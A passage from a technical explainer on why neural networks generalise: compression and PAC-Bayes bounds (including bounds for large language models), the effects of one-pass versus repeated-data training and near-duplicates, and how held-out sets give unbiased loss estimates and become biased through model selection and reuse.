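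√((6,931 + 3) / 2,000,000) = 0.059.

If the model makes no errors on the training set, the square root disappears from the bound. A model with population error e fits all n examples with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−en). Setting exp(−en) equal to δP(h) gives e = (b log 2 + log(1/δ))/n, which limits the population error to 0.0069 for the same model. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this version and gives the full proof.

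To compute a bound, one trains a network, measures its training loss, stores the network as compactly as possible and counts the bits. The architecture and the random starting weights add no bits if they were chosen in advance. The bit count can be too large for the bound to be useful. The smallest GPT-2 language model has 124 million parameters, which take about 4 billion bits at 32 bits each. With a million examples, the added term would be 37, and a term of 1 is enough to make the bound useless.

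### The PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the single model with a probability distribution Q over models. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) David McAllester introduced these bounds in the 1990s. In the version due to John Langford and Matthias Seeger, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

kl(L_n(Q), L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

- **Q**, the posterior, is a distribution over parameter settings. It may depend on the training data.
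- **P**, the prior, is another such distribution, which must not depend on the data.
- **L_n(Q)** and **L(Q)** are the average training error and average population error of a network drawn at random from Q.
- **KL(Q‖P)** is the KL divergence from P to Q, in nats. It takes the place of log(1/P(h)).
- **kl** on the left is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with the two given probabilities.

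One can solve numerically for the largest L(Q) that satisfies the inequality. A weaker but more familiar form is

L(Q) ≤ L_n(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))).

A distribution can add less to the bound than a single model because it specifies the parameters less precisely. Suppose the prior for one weight is a standard normal distribution, and the posterior is normal with mean 1. If the posterior's standard deviation is 0.1, the divergence is 2.3 nats, and if it is 0.01, the divergence is 4.6 nats. Each further decimal place of precision adds another 2.3 nats. The bound is therefore small when training ends in a region where most weights can vary a lot without raising the training error.

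Langford and Rich Caruana applied this idea to small networks in 2002, but according to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), nobody obtained a useful bound for a deep network until 2017. That year, in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They then gave each trained weight its own variance and used gradient descent on the weights and variances to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights.

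For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 0.01 nats per parameter, which makes the right-hand side of the inequality about 0.094. With an average training error of 2.8%, the largest population error that satisfies the inequality is 16.1%, while the square-root form would give about 24%. Across all the networks trained on true labels, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The bound from held-out images was around 3%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

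The guarantee covers a network that draws new weights from Q for every prediction. The network that ordinary training produced had a lower test error, between 1.3% and 1.8%, but no guarantee. Later compression bounds apply to networks with fixed weights. Wilson cites a 2022 result that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a much harder task, for a network with millions of parameters.

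### Bounds for language models

Language models are harder to bound because their log loss has no upper limit and their tokens are not independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) caps the loss by mixing a little uniform probability into every prediction, and treats each whole document as one example. That leaves far fewer examples than tokens, so the method needs extreme compression of the model. It trains only a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices convert into all the changes to the starting weights.

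This produced the first non-vacuous bounds for language model pretraining, but greatly reduced the model's quality. The compressed GPT-2 model had a validation loss of 10.53 bits per token and often generated ungrammatical text. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits, far worse than guessing.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated tokens instead of documents as the data points. They used a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent data, which compares each token's loss with its expected value given the preceding text. With 1.2 trillion tokens, much milder compression was enough, so they could use publicly available LLaMA2 models stored at about 2 bits per parameter.

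| Model | What the bound covers | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing, bits per token | Bound on the rate of wrong top predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, ordinary training | New documents | 70.76 | 15.62 | 100% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, heavily compressed | New documents | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.4% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | New next tokens in the same contexts | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
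| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | New next tokens in the same contexts | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

The larger LLaMA2 model has a worse bound because it takes more bits to describe. At 2 bits per parameter, the square root in the bound is about 0.064 for 7 billion parameters and 0.20 for 70 billion. If the loss can vary over a range of 20 bits, this term adds 1.3 bits to the bound for the smaller model and 4.0 bits for the larger one.

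The token-level bounds in the table limit the average loss over the contexts already in the data set, if each next token were drawn again from its true distribution. They do not limit the population loss defined at the start, which averages over new texts, so a model could in principle do well on the token-level measure and badly in new contexts. The 2024 paper argues that the measure is still informative, because many different tokens could plausibly follow most contexts, so memorising the ones that did follow is not enough. For GPT-2 models of several sizes, an approximation of the measure had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is encouraging, but a correlation across a few related models does not guarantee anything about new text.

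Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound on the same token-level quantity. Their inequality takes account of how much the loss actually varies, so that its largest term is proportional to the complexity instead of its square root. The complexity is roughly the number of bits per parameter times log 2, divided by the number of training tokens per parameter. They give an example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the complexity about 1/9. The gap is then at most

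11/9 + 1/30 + 1.4/3 + 1/10 ≈ 1.8 nats per token.

The terms come from the loss of random guessing, the variation in the loss, the smoothing, and the rounding of the weights. In this example the training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8, well below the 11 nats of random guessing. The bound applies to a smoothed and rounded version of the model. Finzi and colleagues evaluated it on the Pythia family of language models and found that it improved as the models got larger. They also note that the actual gap tends to be extremely small when models see their data only a few times, so 1.8 nats is a very loose limit on the gap.

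More recent work gives bounds for smaller changes to an existing model. If the original model is part of the prior, only the change needs to be described. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for training on problems whose answers a program can check, using updates with very few adjustable numbers. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the performance of optimised prompts. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 216 nats to describe under a uniform prior, which with 1,000 examples gives a gap of up to 0.33. A prior that favoured plausible English and needed only 3 nats per token would reduce this to 0.18. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a PAC-Bayes bound to language models that act as judges. Its bound has a parameter that can be tuned on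 the training data without weakening the guarantee, and the tuned bound equals the Langford–Seeger bound above. All these guarantees need a prior that is independent of the examples, so they don't hold if the original model was trained on those examples.

### Whether the bounds explain generalisation

Wilson argues that these frameworks, some of them decades old, already explain behaviour that people call mysterious. Large networks can represent a very wide range of functions, but training tends to reach compressible ones, and a compressible model that fits its data must generalise. Zhang and colleagues had asked for a measure that distinguishes real labels from random ones, and Dziugaite and Roy's experiment shows that PAC-Bayes bounds provide one.

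Others think the programme has failed. Lawrence Chan (2026), in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, withdraws part of an earlier attack on the field but still calls the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter "genuinely damning" for the older PAC-Bayes and uniform convergence approaches. Chan's more favourable view is based on a different line of theory, which studies very wide networks and has produced a practical rule for transferring training settings from small networks to large ones. Chan thinks this theory does not answer the questions the two papers raised about generalisation.

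In *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, Hoogland (2023) calls risk "a weak foundation" for a theory of learning, says bounds serve mainly as "political benchmarks", and considers compression and PAC-Bayes oversold. Hoogland recommends singular learning theory, which studies the structure of individual models, but has since softened the criticism of risk minimisation.

Part of this disagreement disappears if we separate certificates from explanations. A certificate is a valid upper limit on a population loss, and it can be useful even if nobody knows why the model did well. The compression bounds are certificates, and Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem does not contradict them, because the bounds apply to networks that have been compressed, rounded or randomised. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that such changes may remove the small-scale complexity that makes uniform convergence fail.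 But the bounds are poor certificates for ordinary use. Dziugaite and Roy's limit of 16% was about five times the error measured on held-out images.

An explanation would also have to account for the compressibility. Wilson describes why larger networks are more compressible as an open question, and the mechanism is unclear according to the 2023 paper on language models. Wilson is right that good generalisation is consistent with existing theory, but explaining why a particular network generalises still requires explaining why training finds one with a short description.

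In a reply to Hoogland's post, Ege Erdil asked for theories that make concrete predictions about new cases instead of rationalising known ones. Finzi and colleagues come closest to providing one. They use a model's training curve to estimate how much information it has absorbed, adding up how far the loss on each new token exceeded the final model's loss on it. On the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per training token should fall as models and data sets grow together. At the sizes they tested, the resulting bounds are looser than those from counting bits, but they improve predictably with scale. The prediction relies on the observed shape of the training curve, which Finzi and colleagues acknowledge they cannot explain.

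## Training on fresh data and on repeated data

Bounds computed from the training data are loose partly because the same examples are used to train the model and to evaluate it. A developer with plenty of data can avoid this with one-pass training, also known as online training, in which each example is used for only one update. Every new example then gives an unbiased estimate of the population loss, and of its gradient, at the current parameters. Once training reuses examples, both estimates become biased. How much harm this does has become a practical question, because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text.

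### The first pass

Suppose someone fixes the starting parameters w₀ without looking at the data and then draws examples z₁, z₂ and so on independently from D. Step t of stochastic gradient descent is

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η ∇loss(wₜ₋₁, zₜ),

where η is the step size and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters.

1. The parameters wₜ₋₁ depend only on w₀ and the examples z₁ to zₜ₋₁.
2. The next example, zₜ, is independent of those examples. It is therefore still a draw from D, even for someone who knows wₜ₋₁.
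3. For that person wₜ₋₁ is a fixed setting, and the average of the gradient over draws from D is the gradient of the average.

Therefore

E[∇loss(wₜ₋₁, zₜ) | wₜ₋₁] = ∇L(wₜ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". The same reasoning applies to the loss itself:

E[loss(wₜ₋₁, zₜ) | wₜ₋₁] = L(wₜ₋₁).

This holds for the loss on zₜ before the update, which training software normally records because it computes that loss to find the gradient. In practice each step averages over a batch of examples, which reduces the noise and leaves the estimates unbiased. They are unbiased regardless of the number of parameters or how the optimiser used earlier examples. If the optimiser uses momentum, the new gradient is still an unbiased estimate of the current slope, but the step is not, because it also includes old gradients.

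### The second pass

The regression problem from the first section, with L(w) = (w − 2)² + 1, shows what changes when an example is used again. Training starts at the best slope, w = 2, and the first example is (1, 3), whose noise is +1. The derivative of its loss at w = 2 is 2x(wx − y) = −2, so a step size of 0.25 moves the slope to 2.5.

At a slope of 2.5, the derivative of the population loss is +1, so a gradient step on that loss would move the slope back towards 2. A fresh example also gives a derivative of +1 on average, but the old example (1, 3) gives −1. A second step on it therefore moves the slope further from 2, towards 3, the value that fits this example exactly. The loss on the old example also underestimates the population loss. It is now 0.25, while the population loss has risen to 1.25. Averaged over all possible first examples, the loss on the reused example would be 0.75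 and the population loss 1.25.

When an example is repeated, the proof fails at its second step, because the current parameters already depend on that example. Knowing that the slope is 2.5, for instance, reveals something about the example that moved it there. From the second pass onwards, the gradient on a randomly chosen training example is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the empirical loss L_n at a fixed w, so training follows the empirical loss surface.

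The bias can start out very small. To a first approximation, an update lowers the loss on its own example by the learning rate η times the squared length of the gradient, and later updates on other examples partly undo this reduction. If the steps are small and the training set is large, each example has only a slight effect on the parameters by the time it is used again.

### One path across the surface

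The training curve of a one-pass run is a series of noisy estimates of the population loss, each at a different parameter setting. Averaging the last thousand recorded losses reduces the noise, but it estimates the average population loss of a thousand successive models. While the loss is falling, this average is a little higher than the population loss of the latest model. The curve contains no estimate for the final parameters, so measuring their loss requires evaluating them on new examples.

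A one-pass run gives no direct information about the loss surface away from its path. Each gradient gives the slope at one point, and the next gives it at a point very close by. If a much better model lies beyond a ridge, the recorded losses won't show it. Researchers can estimate the loss at other parameter settings separately, but they can't explore every direction in a model with a billion parameters.

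### How much the noise matters

On a parabola, it is easy to work out what the noise in the gradients does. Suppose the loss is (w − 2)² + 1 and each gradient carries independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The distance from the best slope then changes according to

(new distance) = (1 − 2η) × (old distance) − η × noise.

Because the noise averages zero, the average path is the one gradient descent would take without noise. The variation around that path eventually adds ησ²/(4(1 − η)) to the expected population loss, which is 0.028 for η = 0.1 and σ² = 1. Batches ten times as large reduce this to 0.0028. If the larger batches are introduced in the middle of a run, the gap between the added loss and 0.0028 shrinks by 36% at each step, so about 1% of it remains after ten steps.

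In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version for quadratic losses and report similar behaviour in neural networks. They trained networks on images and on web text with different batch sizes and compared the losses after equal numbers of steps. When training reused the data, small batches often did better in the end, as if the noise steered the model away from poor solutions. In one-pass training, larger batches did better throughout. When they enlarged the batches partway through a one-pass run, the loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, shifted in time.

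Vyas and colleagues conclude that in one-pass training, the noise from small batches mostly affects how fast the model moves along a path and has little influence on which path it takes. Small batches can still be worth using, since each step takes less compute. The claim is empirical and covers common tasks; in some artificial problems, noise helps training escape from a bad minimum. They also found that weight decay can improve one-pass training, so some forms of regularisation can still help when the data are fresh.

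### The Deep Bootstrap experiments

One way to measure the cost of reusing data is to train the same network on fresh data and compare. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, did this for image classifiers. In what they call the real world, a network trains for t steps on n examples, which it sees over many epochs. In the ideal world, the same code runs for the same t steps with fresh examples at every step. The test error in the real world is then

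(test error in the ideal world) + (bootstrap error),

where the bootstrap error is the difference between the two worlds. The more familiar split into training error and generalisation gap is of little use for networks that fit their training set exactly.

The experiment needed far more images than the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set, so Nakkiran and colleagues generated six million similar ones with a diffusion model and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. Real-world networks trained on 50,000 of these images 100 times, and ideal-world networks trained on five million once. For a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a vision transformer, the real-world test error was close to the ideal-world test error, though the errors differed greatly between the three architectures. The convolutional network did best on reused data and also learned fastest on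 fresh data. In a further test with 500 random convolutional architectures, the test errors in the two worlds often ended within 3% of each other.

Both runs ended when the real-world training error fell to 1%. If training had continued, the gap between the two networks would have grown, because the real-world network almost stops changing while the ideal-world network keeps improving. A larger training set takes longer to fit, and most of its benefit in these experiments came from the extra useful training time. In *A New Lens on Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Sedghi and Nakkiran (2021) conclude that a good method should learn quickly from fresh data and slowly from reused data. Randomly cropping and flipping images, for example, helps mainly by delaying the point at which the network fits its training set.

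The two worlds do not agree on population loss when it is measured by log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared soft errors, meaning one minus the probability that a network gives to the correct label, and report that the test losses diverged drastically. To see how this can happen, suppose that for every input one label is correct with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. A network with unlimited fresh data learns to predict 0.9 and 0.1. Its soft error is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18, and its log loss is 0.325. A network that has fitted every training label might confidently predict the common label for 90% of new inputs and the rare one for the rest. If it gives its chosen label a probability of 0.999, its soft error is also about 0.18, but its log loss is about 1.24.

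The bootstrap error is also larger with small training sets or without altered copies of the images, and it can be large in linear regression. Where it is small, explaining why networks generalise reduces to explaining why they learn so quickly from fresh data. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not yet explain that either.

### Why language models now see text more than once

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that most large language models before 2023 were trained for a single epoch. Some models are still trained this way. For example, *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a run on 400 billion tokens from a pool of about 450 billion, with no document repeated. Apart from the effect of near-duplicates, the training loss in such a run tracks the population loss on its mixture of sources.

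*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3%. At those rates, computing power would increase about 1,000-fold in five years and web text by 16%. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes training for several epochs as becoming the standard.

The companies with the strongest closed models publish little about how often their models see each document, so the evidence on current practice comes mostly from open models. Their developers tend to repeat some sources and not others:

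- *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models that trained for four epochs on about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text before moving to a different mixture.
- The developers of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) repeated the best web text and synthetic text for several epochs and left out large pools of medium quality.
- Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) switched from a diverse mixture to a higher-quality one about three quarters of the way through pretraining, and gave extra weight to a collection of filtered PDF documents in the second phase.
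- The two models in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) trained on more than 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion. With an earlier, hand-designed mixture, the developers had found that they were repeating the most valuable subsets too often.

Repeating good text can be better than adding worse text. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that training for up to ten epochs on a strictly filtered data set could beat training for one epoch on the ten times larger set that contained it, if they adjusted the training recipe. Because the two sets have different distributions, this result does not mean that repeated examples are more useful than fresh ones from the same distribution.

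### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that saw 44 billion tokens four times finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion tokens once. (The validation loss is the loss on held-out text.) They fitted a formula in which U unique tokens, repeated R times after the first epoch, are worth about

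U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh data, 16 epochs are worth 10.5, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16.

The formula gives the same multiplier for every size of data set. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* that this is wrong for linear regression with noisy labels. A single pass with the best constant step size leaves two kinds of error. The first arises because training has not finished, and further passes reduce it. The second comes from noise in the labels and depends only on the number of examples. As the data set grows, the first kind makes up a larger share of the total error, so extra passes can remove a larger share of it.

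If the inputs vary equally in all directions, N repeated examples can be worth at most about (log N)/4 times as many fresh ones, ignoring terms that become negligible for large N. This limit is 3.5 times for a million examples and 5.2 times for a billion. With a mixture of common and very rare features and no label noise, the limit grows faster, as a power of N. More passes still cannot teach the model about a feature absent from its sample. Yan and colleagues also trained a language model with 300 million parameters on between 0.2 and 2 billion tokens for 100 epochs. About the first four epochs were nearly as good as fresh data, and further epochs stayed useful for longer when there was more unique text.

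The value of repeated data also depends on the number of parameters. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of five sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, and calculated how many fresh tokens would have produced the same loss as each repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to one half after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300.

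They also compared each repeated run with a run on the same total number of tokens, all fresh. The extra loss from repetition was roughly

0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens.

For a model with 300 million parameters, training for four epochs on six billion unique tokens would raise the loss by about 0.003 bits per byte compared with training on fresh data. With only 600 million unique tokens, the increase would be about 0.03.

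When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with two billion. When the unique data grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs hardly changed. This explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate less repetition. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the best number of repetitions also differs substantially between high-quality domains.

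The order of the repeats can matter as much as their number. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, going through one part of the data several times before moving on to the next gave a loss up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than spreading the same repeats over the whole run.

### When more epochs make the model worse

In the 2023 formula, more epochs can never raise the population loss. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the loss rise in some runs but did not model this, because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text.

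In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained language models on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. The validation loss reached its minimum after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while the training loss continued to fall. Larger models reached the minimum in fewer epochs. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) used a smaller collection, 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text, and reports that the validation loss reached its minimum after about five epochs and had risen by 2.7 to 2.8 nats by epoch 32.

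Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on computing power, and found that the results depended heavily on the training recipe. With standard settings, a model with 300 million parameters overfitted after too many epochs. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, even when trained for its best number of epochs, did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, step size and the number of epochs together. The best weight decay was 1.6 for the 300-million-parameter model and 3.2 for the two largest models, more than 30 times the usual 0.1. The best number of epochs was 16 for the two smaller models and eight for the two larger ones. After this tuning, the validation loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43 nats per token.

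Batch size also acts as a form of regularisation. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (October 2026), Min trained models on a billion tokens and tuned the other settings separately for each batch size. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best validation loss was 3.124 with batches of 512 sequences and 2.977 with batches of 64. Late in training, the larger batches gave a lower training loss but a higher validation loss. Batches of 16 also did worse than batches of 64, because the additional steps led to overfitting. The benefit of moderately small batches fits the finding of Vyas and colleagues that gradient noise can help when data are reused, but not in a single pass.

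Min also repacked the documents in a new order for each epoch. Language models train on sequences of fixed length, each packed with several documents or parts of documents, so a new order means the model rarely trains on exactly the same sequence twice. Repacking allowed many more useful epochs when combined with weight decay on the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary and the use of one such table for both input and output.

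| Parameters | Unique tokens | Training recipe | Epochs at the lowest validation loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 million | 7.4 million | Fixed | About 5 | *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* |
| 300 million | 200 million | Tuned weight decay | 16 | Kim and colleagues |
| 1.4 billion | 200 million | Tuned weight decay | 8 | Kim and colleagues |
| 127 million | 1 billion | Fixed | About 15 | Chai and Xiong |
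| 2 billion | 1 billion | Fixed | About 4 | Chai and Xiong |
| 1.5 billion | 1 billion | Batches of 512 | 8 | Min |
| 1.5 billion | 1 billion | Batches of 64 | 20 | Min |
| 1.5 billion | 1 billion | Batches of 64, repacking and vocabulary changes | 32 | Min |
| 153 million | 1 billion | Tuned batches, repacking and vocabulary changes | 240 | Min |

There is evidently no single number of epochs after which repetition becomes harmful. The best number of epochs for Min's 1.5-billion-parameter model quadrupled without any new text. But these models and data sets are small. For 70 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens, Min extrapolates to more than 200 epochs and over 20 years of training, but offers these figures only as an illustration.

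Training several models and averaging their predictions also delays overfitting. In a simplified model with squared error, Yang, Miao and Bordelon separate the error that all the models share from the error peculiar to each. For M models, the expected loss is

shared error + (one model's error − shared error) / M.

If one model's expected squared error is 1.0 and the part shared across models is 0.6, averaging four models gives an error of 0.7. In their theory, which assumes noiseless labels and as many parameters as examples, the shared part stays bounded during long training while each model's own error keeps growing. Averaging therefore removes much of the late rise in loss, but not the errors that come from the common sample. In their language experiments, an average of four models had a validation loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model of twice the width. Kim and colleagues estimate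 that tuned ensembles of large models trained on 200 million tokens can match the loss the standard recipe would reach with about five times as many.

### Near-duplicates

A training run can repeat data even if it uses each document only once, because much of the web consists of copies, templates and paraphrases. Duplicates alone do not bias the gradient. If a standard licence text makes up one in every thousand documents under D, independent draws will produce it repeatedly, and each is still a fresh draw. Repetition becomes a problem when a text is much more common in the sample than in the population. If a crawler collects one blog post from a hundred mirror sites, those hundred documents are not independent draws, and new text will contain the post far less often. By the hundredth copy, the parameters already depend on the post's contents, as they would in a second epoch.

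Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured how much exact copies in the training data harm a model. In each run, 90% of the training tokens came from documents seen once and 10% from a smaller pool of repeated documents. The harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. A few repeats of a large pool are almost as good as fresh data, and a very small pool may be easy to memorise without much effect on the rest of the model. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. That model reached the same final loss as one trained without repeats on 67% of the computing power. For a model a tenth of that size, the worst case was about 1,400 repeats of a much smaller pool.

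Software can find exact copies and many close ones, but whether two documents count as duplicates depends partly on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 English documents into other languages and compared the gradients from each document and its translations. In weak models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as the language. In stronger models, the gradients from a document and its translation pointed in more similar directions, so the translation acted more like a second copy.

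They offer a rough formula for the effect. Suppose that n documents express K equally common meanings, and let ρ be the share of the variation in gradients that depends on meaning. The documents then provide about as much independent information about the gradient as

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

unrelated ones. With a billion documents and 100 million meanings, that is 500 million for ρ = 0.1 and 167 million for ρ = 0.5. Since ρ rises as models improve, the same collection becomes effectively smaller for a better model.

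Larger collections also contain more near-duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues compared about 190 million documents from an already deduplicated web collection. At large sizes, the typical distance between a document and its nearest neighbour shrank much faster than expected from the trend at small sizes. In a collection of synthetic text, this faster shrinking began at about a tenth of the size. They could not train models large enough to treat translations as duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a worst case in their training experiments. Limiting the number of unique documents did little harm to the smallest models, which had 34 million parameters, and increasingly more to larger ones, up to 344 million. A developer who predicts a large model's loss from small models may therefore predict too low a loss, and copies that end up in both the training and held-out sets can hide the error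 by lowering the held-out loss.

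## Estimating the population loss of a trained model

If training reused its examples, the final training loss is a biased estimate of the finished model's population loss. The simplest remedy is to measure the model's loss on a held-out set of examples from D that were not used in training.

### Held-out examples

Because these held-out examples are independent of the trained parameters, the mean loss over m of them is an unbiased estimate of the population loss. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by √m. The developer can estimate that standard deviation from the held-out losses, without any theory of the model or how it was trained.

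In the regression problem, the trained slope of 5/3 has a population loss of 1.111. Its squared errors on new examples have a standard deviation of 1.57, so the average over 1,000 held-out examples has a standard error of 0.050. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of the accuracy measured on 1,000 examples is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points.

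Two models are easier to compare on the same examples. The slopes 5/3 and 2 differ in population loss by 0.111. With a separate set of 1,000 examples for each, the standard error of the difference is 0.067, so the better slope could have the higher estimated loss. With a shared set, the standard error is only 0.022, because the same noise affects both estimates.

The error bar can be too small when large losses are rare. In the earlier rare-event example, a held-out set that doesn't contain the event gives an estimated loss and standard error of zero. If the loss has a known cap, Hoeffding's inequality gives a safer interval.

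### Choosing the best of many models

The estimate is unbiased only if nobody used the held-out set to choose the model. Suppose 100 models each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, and a developer tests them all on the same 1,000 examples. Their scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The highest of 100 scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring model gets about 83%, although it is no better than the others.

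| Number of models tested | Average best score, 1,000 examples | Average best score, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| 10,000 | 84.7% | 81.5% |

The same bias makes the minimised training loss underestimate the population loss, though training searches over all parameters instead of choosing among 100 models. The bias is smaller for real models because they tend to fail on the same examples. If the scores of any two models have a correlation of 0.75, the best of the 100 scores is 81.6% on average.

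Developers commonly guard against the bias by holding out two sets. They use the validation set to choose among models and settings, and they evaluate only the final choice on the test set. This works only once, because if they change the model in response to a disappointing test score, they are using the test set as a second validation set.

### Reusing a held-out set

The error in held-out estimates grows slowly with the number of models if the list of models is fixed in advance, because the union bound depends only on the logarithm of that number. The error can grow much faster if each result influences what the developer tries next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 20,000 generated examples, split equally into a training set and a held-out set. Each example had 10,000 normally distributed attributes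 and a random label of +1 or −1, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on new data of this kind.

The simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in the training set and the held-out set and was at least 0.01 in size in both. The final classifier took a vote among 500 of the attributes that passed. It scored over 63% on both sets.

A short calculation reproduces this number. A correlation of 0.01 is one standard deviation here, so about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass by chance, and their held-out correlations average about 0.015. On a held-out example, the 500 votes sum to an average of about 7.6 in favour of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 22, so the classifier is right 63% of the time. On a fresh example, the votes average zero. A single test on 10,000 fresh examples has a standard error of half a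 percentage point, so the held-out score was 26 standard errors too high. Cross-validation would not have helped, as Dwork and colleagues point out, because it would also have used the same data to choose the attributes and test the result.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out set:

1. The analyst submits a function with values between 0 and 1, such as the error of a classifier.
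2. Thresholdout computes the function's average on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average.
4. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

An analyst who is not overfitting therefore learns almost nothing about the held-out set. The proof uses differential privacy, a property of randomised algorithms whose output hardly depends on any one example. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number on which the analyst has overfitted grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout estimated the accuracy to within its threshold of 0.04. In a variant with 20 weakly informative attributes,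 the analyst still found a good classifier.

With the constants in the theorem, the guarantee requires about 100 million held-out examples to answer 1,000 questions to within 0.04 with 95% confidence and a budget of 10. Evaluating 1,000 models fixed in advance, with the same tolerance and confidence, takes about 3,300. Dwork and colleagues ran their experiments with much weaker settings than the proof requires. A tolerance of four points is also too coarse for developers who are looking for improvements of half a point.

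They also describe a simpler safeguard, giving short answers. Suppose a leaderboard reveals only whether each submission beats the previous best. After 20 submissions it has revealed 20 bits, so across all possible sequences of answers, a participant with a fixed strategy could submit at most about a million different models. With 10,000 test examples, a union bound over these models puts all their scores within 0.030 of the true values with 95% confidence. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a scheme that likewise returns only a yes or no for each hypothesis.

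### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured the damage by building new test sets. They took images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. (For ImageNet they copied the validation set, which most papers used for testing.)

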